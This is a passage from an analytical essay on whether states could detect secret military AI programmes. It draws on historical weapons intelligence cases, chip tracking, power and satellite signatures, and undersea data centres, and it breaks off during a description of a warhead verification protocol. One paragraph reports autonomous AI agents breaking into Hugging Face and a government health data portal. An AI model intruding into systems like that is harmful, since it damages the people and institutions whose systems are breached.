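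In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival gained a decisive lead, perhaps with a cyberattack that spoiled a training run and, as a last resort, by bombing a data centre. Each state would expect this and so would not try for dominance. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also warned that a US Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide and would invite such an attack.

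A scheme in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects works only if they can see those projects. Barnett and Scher note that it needs an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough that other states can follow a project's progress and interfere with it. They think visibility is probably high at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They rate the risk of war as high under both the sabotage scheme and a US national project. They estimate that the risk of losing control of AI is medium under the sabotage scheme and high under a national project, because the threat of sabotage would at least slow development.

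Poor visibility is dangerous because it may lead a government to attack a rival's project that is probably harmless. Suppose the government would lose 100 units if its rival gained a lasting military lead, and 20 from retaliation if it destroyed the rival's data centre. On average, it does better by striking as soon as it thinks such a lead is more than 20 per cent likely, so it would attack even a project it thought 79 per cent likely to be harmless. The owner of a harmless project could avoid this by showing what it was doing, but that would also show its rival where to strike.

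Rivals most need to know the purpose of an AI programme, but its facilities are easier to see. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the same building could be used to train a chatbot, a hacking tool or a system to direct drones. The proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors depends on states recognising a bid for dominance before it succeeds, and the visible evidence may show only that someone is training a large system.

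Other policies can unintentionally make a rival's AI work harder to observe. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The limits may slow Chinese developers, but they may also move some work from rented machines, whose owners can at least measure how much computing a customer uses, to Chinese facilities that Americans cannot enter.

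### The Beijing Military City inference

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex in south-west Beijing might conceal a data centre for training AGI. His suggestion is a good test of what outsiders can conclude from secrecy. The complex, which the Financial Times had previously reported on, covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction.

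Webster argued that a command centre would provide a cover story for the guards and the digging. He said the site has room for a very large data centre, and a nearby lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. Training also works better on one large campus than on several distant ones, he argued, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Webster acknowledged that his review, which he called preliminary and non-specialist, had found no public evidence of large-scale computing there, but added that a government with a covert programme would try to hide the evidence.

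Almost all of these features are just as likely if the complex is only a command centre. A command centre would also have guards, tunnels and plenty of land, so by the probability formula given earlier these features barely change the odds. Webster's size comparison is also misleading. He compared the whole complex with a "~92 acre campus" that Meta planned in Louisiana, but that figure matches the 4 million square feet of floor space that Meta announced. The Louisiana site covers about 2,250 acres, more than the Beijing complex. Training also doesn't require a single campus, since Google has said that it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

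The remark about concealment is the weakest step, because a failure to find evidence can never make it more likely that the programme exists, however good the Chinese government is at hiding things. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the complex hides an AGI data centre. If a quick search would find signs of a real one 10 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. If a specialist search would find signs half the time, finding nothing lowers it to about 2.6 per cent. If concealment were perfect, the chance would stay at 5 per cent.

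Webster said only that the complex "may" have this role, and no public evidence rules it out. His essay reasonably suggests where specialists might look, for instance for the electricity supply such a data centre would need, but it is much too weak to support a decision to race or to sabotage anything.

Better evidence of China's aims is public. CSET, the Georgetown centre, studied published research and concluded that Chinese claims to be working towards general AI are genuine. It found that this work is most concentrated in the Beijing area. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) describes AGI as a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. In January 2025 the Chinese army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, ran a full page on how AGI might change war. The commentary with an English translation of that article, *Reflections on Warfare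 Brought by AGI* (2026), says that China's AI laboratories know they are severely short of resources. It also warns that Washington could escalate needlessly if it overestimates China's ambitions and be caught off guard if it underestimates them.

These sources make it fairly likely that China wants AGI. The claim that its army is secretly building AGI under a particular hill is much narrower. Chinese analysts could reason about a guarded American site the same way Webster did about Beijing, and they could also cite a published American proposal for a secret project.

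### What the US–China channel has exchanged

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Public accounts up to 24 November describe talks about the channel and plans for what the two countries might report through it, but none mentions a message being sent.

The two governments had already held a first dialogue on AI that month, as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, and their teams discussed AI's risks and public benefits, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)), although both governments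 announced the incident channel and a further dialogue.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use its term. If so, the Chinese government did not follow the agreement in its statement the next day.

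Neither statement defines an incident. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, the next round would have to settle which events to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, pointed out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

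On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). UDN reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. These accounts were published too early to show whether the dialogue took place or what the two countries exchanged.

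The most specific result for military AI so far comes from a television interview. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These rules are very different, because a general who approved a bombing campaign would satisfy the second even if a model then chose every target without further review. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. By contrast, in November 2024 the White House put into writing an understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

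Neither government could easily check whether the other kept to even the weaker rule, because an officer's approval leaves no evidence that a satellite could photograph. Until someone writes the rule down and finds a way to test compliance, it is close to the cheap talk described earlier, though either leader would probably suffer some diplomatic harm for openly contradicting it.

An incident channel has the more modest purpose of stopping an accident from looking like an attack. The danger is real, since autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as writing that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it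 was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not deliberate. Because an attacker would also claim it was an accident, the government reporting the incident would probably have to hand over the agents' logs and instructions to be believed, and these could show a rival how that government's systems work and where they are weak.

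## How past judgments of secret weapons programmes fared

A government that misjudges a rival's AI programme may not find out for decades. The truth about some older weapons programmes eventually came out after a defeat, a defection or a change of leaders, and can now be compared with what outsiders believed at the time. Four useful cases are the German atomic project, the Soviet biological weapons programme, Iraq's programmes before 2003 and South Africa's nuclear weapons.

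### The German atomic project

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, and the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazi government. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the American research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943.

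Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German scientists had seen the same possibilities, and his warning also supported his request to speed up the American project. He was right that the Germans understood the physics. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, they expected building a bomb to take an immense effort, and by the end of 1942 they had decided that the effort was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never expanded it into an industrial programme like the American one.

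British intelligence had more or less worked out by the end of 1943 that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. Its sources could easily account for Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he would not rule one out, because Germany reportedly had enough uranium and its scientists had shown an early interest.

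Groves was too cautious about the evidence. His own project was showing that making bomb material took enormous plants, which Germany could hardly have hidden from both spies and bombers. But it made sense for him to act cautiously, since preparing for a German bomb that didn't exist would waste money, while ignoring a real one might lose the war. Officials who reason this way should keep the decision to prepare for a weapon separate from their estimate of whether it exists, or they will gradually come to believe it probably does.

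To find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, Groves sent the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists, into Europe with the advancing armies. In November 1944 it captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far behind even in reactor research. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he later said the mission succeeded because it arrived before anyone could remove or alter the documents and questioned witnesses before they had time to prepare. Groves seems to have remained doubtful until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and their materials.

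Many scientists had joined the American atomic bomb project to deter Hitler, but by late 1944 they were building a weapon to use against Japan, which had no atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and later said that his reason for being there had gone.

American intelligence made the opposite mistake with the Soviet atomic programme. The historian Houghton recounts that in September 1949 the intelligence agencies were shocked to discover that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

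### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the treaty has no formal inspection process and relies on members to report on themselves. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under various civilian covers.

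Western governments suspected part of this. In 1979 anthrax killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. By the mid-1980s the United States and Britain had collected a good deal of intelligence pointing to an offensive programme. But *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) reports that senior policymakers paid attention only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late 1989 and described the programme's nature and scale.

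Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that Soviet officials chose to continue the deception. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet denials, and the ministry backed down. In May, after the British and American ambassadors had protested, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme. Gorbachev could therefore have been sincere about openness and still have given foreigners false assurances.

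British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations beforehand had given their hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials closed the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At another, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Staff at Pasechnik's old institute said its milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived, because the excuses fitted a weapons programme much better than drug research.

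In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. That year another defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, reached the United States. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and had taken part in the 1991 visits on the Soviet side, so he could confirm that the Soviets had deceived the visitors. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on further visits. Western teams visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and at three of them they saw features such as large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing germs as aerosols, and space for filling weapons.

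Kelly thought the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about these places, but they produced no single conclusive piece of evidence. Russia defined each site by legal ownership, so the teams could not enter suspicious buildings next door without giving up another visit. Russia never let them into the military sites. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how Soviet leaders had made decisions about the programme, so defectors could describe what they had built much better than why they had been told to build it.

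The Russians also inspected American sites, where they saw derelict production and filling equipment from before 1969, when the United States gave up biological weapons. They wrongly claimed that the Americans were keeping it in reserve. Their visits to two Pfizer sites alarmed the American drug industry, and Kelly believed that this reaction contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the treaty.

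Pasechnik came forward 14 years after the treaty took effect. If one employee in a thousand leaked each year, as assumed earlier, a programme with 10,000 staff would have produced about ten disclosures a year, and the Soviet programme was larger. Employees in a police state can be far less likely to speak out, so an absence of leaks from a large Chinese military AI programme would be less reassuring than the same absence from an American one.

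### Iraq before 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in facilities it hid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was inspecting its declared ones (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). After the war, Iraq invented an elaborate cover story for Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, and did not admit to its biological weapons until 1995. American analysts therefore had good reason to expect deception in 2002, when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

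The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to search for the weapons, worked there from May 2003 to September 2004. Under its second head, Charles Duelfer, it concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the other volumes of its final report that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". The WMD Commission (2005), the US inquiry into the intelligence failure, called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments. In findings quoted by Drumheller and Monaghan, it blamed poor intelligence collection, serious errors of analysis and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis was assumption.

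One of those assumptions was that Iraq must be hiding something. The Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that analysts had presumed an active programme, read ambiguous evidence as support for it and played down evidence against it. When a search found nothing, they could attribute that to Iraqi skill at concealment. The argument about the Beijing complex makes the same mistake, but in Iraq's case it helped to start a war. UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in the four months before the invasion and found no stockpiles, which should have made analysts less confident.

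The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from a defector code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence held him and would not let American officers question him directly. Pasechnik and Curveball both told detailed technical stories that fitted what their listeners already suspected. Visits to his institutes and a second senior defector later supported Pasechnik's account, but nobody had confirmed Curveball's before the United States presented it to the UN Security Council.

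According to RFE/RL, the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein had been deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, mainly to deter Iran. Many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether the weapons existed, so even a well-placed and honest general could have misled a foreign spy.

The survey group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once economic sanctions ended. If so, outsiders were partly right about his intention but wrong about his capability. The evidence about his intention is weaker than the evidence about his capability, however. The investigators found no written plan and no group of planners, and relied heavily on former officials' memories of Saddam's occasional remarks. Many of these officials were prisoners who feared prosecution. The investigators checked their statements against captured documents where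 they could, but documents about oil contracts or equipment purchases were only indirect evidence of what Saddam hoped to do later.

### South Africa's declaration

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and had begun a seventh. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, but South Africa denied having such a programme. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the bombs dismantled. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that autumn.

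South Africa's list of nuclear material included the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, but not what the uranium had been used for. Inspectors could weigh and test it, but they had no official account of its purpose until De Klerk told parliament about the weapons in March 1993, more than a year after inspections began.

The inspectors checked that the list was correct by measuring the material on it. Checking that it was complete was harder, since South Africa could have accurately declared most of its uranium and hidden enough for a bomb. The inspectors therefore worked out how much highly enriched uranium the country could ever have produced, using years of operating records from the pilot plant that had enriched it and interviews with people who had worked there. After de Klerk's announcement, they also examined records of how workers had dismantled each bomb, visited the former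 weapons buildings, and watched South Africa make the Kalahari test shafts unusable.

The calculation depends on the fact that an enrichment plant does not create or destroy uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. It only moves it around:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 left in the waste

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has processed 100,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.45 per cent uranium-235, the plant must have made about 291 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. If the waste contains 0.425 per cent, the plant must have made about 319 kg. The extra 28 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon. An error of 0.025 percentage points in measuring the waste could therefore hide that much material.

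The IAEA's early calculations for the pilot plant showed an apparent discrepancy. In September 1993 the agency reported that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced, and that it had found no sign that South Africa had kept any part of the weapons programme. These findings did not prove that nothing was missing. South Africa had also destroyed many of the programme's technical documents before the announcement, which helped to keep bomb designs from spreading but left the inspectors with less to check. The IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use.

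The inspectors could not verify why South Africa had given up its bombs. De Klerk said the threat from Soviet and Cuban forces in the region had faded. Some critics suspected that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. The uranium records are consistent with both explanations.

### Missed programmes and imagined ones

Outsiders can miss a real programme or imagine one that does not exist. They can also be right that a programme exists but wrong about its size, as they were with the German and Soviet programmes.

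| Case | What outsiders believed | What was true | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | A bomb might be close | A modest research project | Captured papers, sites and scientists |
| Soviet Union, 1975–89 | An offensive programme was likely, but its scale was unclear | A vast programme at dozens of sites | Defectors, visits and Yeltsin's admission, though not for the military sites |
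| Iraq, 2002–03 | Weapons existed and the programmes were active | Iraq had no stockpiles but probably hoped to rebuild | Occupation, searches, documents and interviews |
| South Africa, 1977–93 | Weapons were likely but unconfirmed | Six bombs, later dismantled | De Klerk's admission, then records and measurements |

Trying not to miss secret weapons programmes can make analysts more likely to infer ones that do not exist. Analysts had missed Iraq's secret nuclear work before 1991, so in 2002 they had a strong reason not to trust a lack of evidence.

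Physical evidence best distinguished real programmes from imagined ones when it was hard to explain innocently. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, but a drug institute has little use for a chamber that tests germs in explosions. Without independent checks, an honest insider and a fabricator could be hard to tell apart. Documents were especially strong evidence when officials had no chance to alter them, as in Strasbourg. Investigators often needed access to obtain or test the other kinds of evidence, but the Soviet visits show that access can reveal much less when the host has months to prepare.

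Outsiders learned the truth about these programmes only after an invasion, a political collapse or a voluntary admission. Nobody judging an American or Chinese military AI programme can count on any of these. The evidence available before then is therefore a better guide to what outsiders can expect now, and it gave mixed results. British intelligence judged Germany well by drawing conclusions from the absence of evidence. American analysts misjudged Iraq partly because they explained that absence away.

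These four cases cannot show how often such judgments are wrong. Historians know about them because the truth came out, so programmes that are still secret are missing from the list. Failures also attract more attention than correct judgments. If agencies had assessed 100 suspected programmes and been right about 90, there would still be ten mistakes to write about. Calculating an error rate would require a list of all the judgments, including routine ones such as a correct finding that a factory made fertiliser.

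Baker gives a broader record for nuclear treaties, with a similar limit. The IAEA's older safeguards focused on declared sites and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Its stronger system, which most countries with significant nuclear material have accepted since the 1990s, has had no known major failure. But almost no state is known to have pursued a bomb under it, so it has hardly been seriously tested.

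### How AI compares with nuclear and biological weapons

Baker also asks whether states could verify an agreement on training large AI models with thousands of specialised chips. Nuclear inspectors faced similar problems, since they had to check companies and governments, protect commercial and military secrets, and keep track of equipment that also had peaceful uses. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties in checking AI hardware could become no worse than ones that states managed in nuclear arms control.

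This is encouraging, but Baker compares each difficulty with whichever nuclear treaty handled something similar, and no single treaty handled all of them. The conclusion also depends on inspection methods that still need development, and it covers how companies and governments train models rather than what armed forces do with them afterwards.

AI differs most from nuclear weapons in the traces it leaves. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. A data centre draws power and gives off heat, but inspectors can't tell from either what the centre is training. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to examine a state's software to decide whether the state was complying.

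An even more basic difference is that a model can be copied without removing the original. Uranium in a hidden bomb is missing from somewhere else, which is why the South African calculation was possible. If a state deleted a dangerous model in front of inspectors, they could not use a similar calculation to show that no copy remained. They would have to trust the staff and the access records, or control the chips that a copy would need to run on.

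In these respects, biological weapons are probably a closer comparison. The Soviet institutes could do medical and military research with much the same equipment, and a few months' notice let them hide what they had been doing. The operators of a data centre could switch from military to civilian work much faster, since they would only have to load a different program. Kelly recommended that states give a full account of their past programmes. This would also help with AI, because inspectors could compare what they saw with a specific claim.

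States may also be unwilling to accept checks as intrusive as nuclear ones. Wasil and colleagues expect the openness governments allow to depend on how dangerous they think AI is. Governments had seen what the bomb could do before they negotiated nuclear inspections, but some of the dangers of AI are still speculative. Baker therefore suggests starting with a limited verification system that states could quickly extend, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

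AI is easier to inspect than nuclear programmes in one respect, because a few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, whereas uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread across many countries. Inspectors could count chips and keep accounts of them, much as they do of uranium. Chips missing from a declared data centre could then point to a secret one. But like South Africa's first list, these accounts would not show what the declared items were for.

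## Checking computing facilities without exposing their secrets

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement begin with chips and electricity, because inspectors can count chips and measure how much power they use but cannot observe a developer's intentions. The thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model are also much harder to hide than its data and code. The proposals call the computing capacity of these chips "compute".

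*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that operators have accurately declared what their chips did, and that nobody is using large numbers of undeclared chips. The second task is necessary because even a perfect check of every declared data centre would miss an undeclared one.

### Tracing chips to their owners

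Company accounts are the easiest place to start looking for undeclared facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) reported that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million had gone to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that further work could trace many of these too, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treated that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

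The figures are probably in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, rather than counts of physical chips. They come from the research institute Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Owners* measures holdings in this unit. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for instance, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's share at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The missing million could therefore be about 430,000 chips as fast as the TPUv7, or a much larger number of old ones.

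The estimate also depends on some fragile assumptions. Epoch AI infers who owns the chips from sellers' revenue, analysts' estimates and buyers' capital spending, not from a direct count. It puts chips it cannot assign to an owner in a category called "Other", so an error about a large company changes the size of that category. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake about Oracle that had inflated "Other" by around 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire amount supposedly missing.

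The totals also cover chips sold rather than chips in use. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming that chips start operating three months after sale. That left about 4 million in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation, where a thief or a government could divert them. The stock has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, according to Epoch AI.

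Smuggling may explain much of the missing million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.1 million for China appears to exclude these.

The missing million is therefore a measure of how much public researchers don't know, and weak evidence that anyone has a secret cluster. It isn't a reliable upper limit on secret computing either, because a company whose chips are fully traced could lend 100,000 of them to a secret government project without changing the ownership figures. Those figures also don't show where the chips are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total.

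### Following new chips from the factory

Governments could keep better track of future chips than of existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

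Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training a model across several sites, so a cheat may not need a single large campus. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They would need permission to enter but no new technology.

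A chip could instead prove roughly where it is by replying to a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than about 300 km from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can send replies from a different computer while the chip works somewhere else, which Scher and Thiergart regard as the method's main weakness.

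Customs records can reveal chips that are missing from the accounts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap of more than $3 billion fits well with smuggling and is hard to explain by the usual differences in how countries value or date the same shipment. The records don't identify the buyer or the building the servers went to.

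### The power draw of a hidden cluster

Suppose a state hides a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the missing million. An H100 can draw about 0.7 kW, and a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its AI chips, because it also has to run other equipment and cool everything:

100,000 × 0.7 kW = 70 MW for the chips

70 MW × 2 = 140 MW for the facility

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents implies 100 MW for 100,000, while *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses about 150 MW. A cluster running at 140 MW all year would consume 1.2 terawatt-hours, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a cluster built with them would need less power for the same computing capacity.

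A grid operator would notice a steady 140 MW load but might not know what caused it. Aluminium smelters and chemical plants also run day and night, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 MW. An outsider would need the utility's cooperation to see its records, and a state that controls the utility can refuse. The state could also build its own power station at the site.

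Satellites don't need anyone's permission. The best clue they offer is cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as a facility gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, often with cooling towers | Far more cooling than a building of about 2,000 square metres normally needs |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Equipment like that on a hospital or hotel |
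| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container with nothing unusual outside |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in a sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. They warn that the 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis. The owners of those data centres were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state put its cooling plant underground or inside a factory, inspectors could not rule out a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though both think one near 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

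Searching for smaller facilities also produces more false alarms. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary data centres as secret AI facilities, inspectors would have up to 13 false leads when searching above 10 MW and up to 300 when searching above 0.1 MW. In the wider search, they would also have to consider the millions of other commercial buildings that use as much power as the smallest data centres.

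### What people can add

A computing facility needs people to install its chips, repair its cooling and pay its electricity bill, and any of them might disclose what they know. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, proposes whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers, technicians and hardware sellers. National intelligence agencies would also be expected to watch for state projects that buy chips through unofficial channels.

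The draft argues that whistleblowers are likely to come forward because states would sign such a treaty only if people were already widely worried about AI. But staff at a secret military site might worry more about a rival cheating, and their government would select them for loyalty. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that even a vast workforce can keep such a secret for years. At the leak rate assumed earlier, a data centre with 200 staff would have only an 18 per cent chance of exposure within a year.

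Human sources are most useful when combined with the other records. If a technician mentions an odd cooling contract, analysts can check the building against satellite images, and interviewers can ask about mismatches in customs records.

### Data centres under the sea

A state might also try to hide a cluster on the seabed. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander has commercial capsules off Hainan. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues asked whether anyone could secretly train a frontier model on the seabed using 100,000 H100-equivalents.

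Power and cooling are the easier problems to solve. Undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW that such a cluster might need, and seawater would remove the heat. The cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares, though no one has verifiably run a capsule that powerful underwater.

Maintenance is much harder. While training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one roughly every half hour. Staff can solve many of these problems by restarting software, but others require someone to clean an optical cable or reseat a plug. In present designs, that requires lifting the capsule out of the water. A state could instead install many spare chips and connections,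 but this would take a great deal of money and time.

Once the capsules were running, outsiders would struggle to find them. Currents would usually disperse the heat before satellites could measure it. A listening device might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but it would normally have to be inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequencies.

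Teague and colleagues therefore think that outsiders would be most likely to notice the construction or repeated servicing. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle power cables of the size needed. Analysts can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure hulls. But if a state finished laying its cables before a treaty took effect, analysts would have missed the best opportunity to notice the work.

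The researchers conclude that cheating would be much easier in a mine or a building disguised as a factory than on the seabed, since staff could repair the machines and lorries could deliver equipment without attracting attention. This ranking is a reasoned judgement, because they assessed the underwater option in detail but the land sites only briefly. It suggests that investigators should spend more effort on power supplies and industrial buildings than on the seabed.

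### Proving a warhead is real without revealing its design

Inspectors at a declared site know where the chips are, but the operator may not want to reveal what those chips compute. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. They may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead before a country gets credit for dismantling it, but a detailed image would show how to build one.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge check convinces someone that a statement is true without teaching them anything else. Theirs compares the object with a warhead that the inspector can assume is real, for example because it came from a randomly chosen missile on duty:

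1. The host country fires neutrons through both objects. Detectors behind them count how many get through at each point, which depends on the design.
2. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a real warhead would let 300 neutrons reach a detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads 700.
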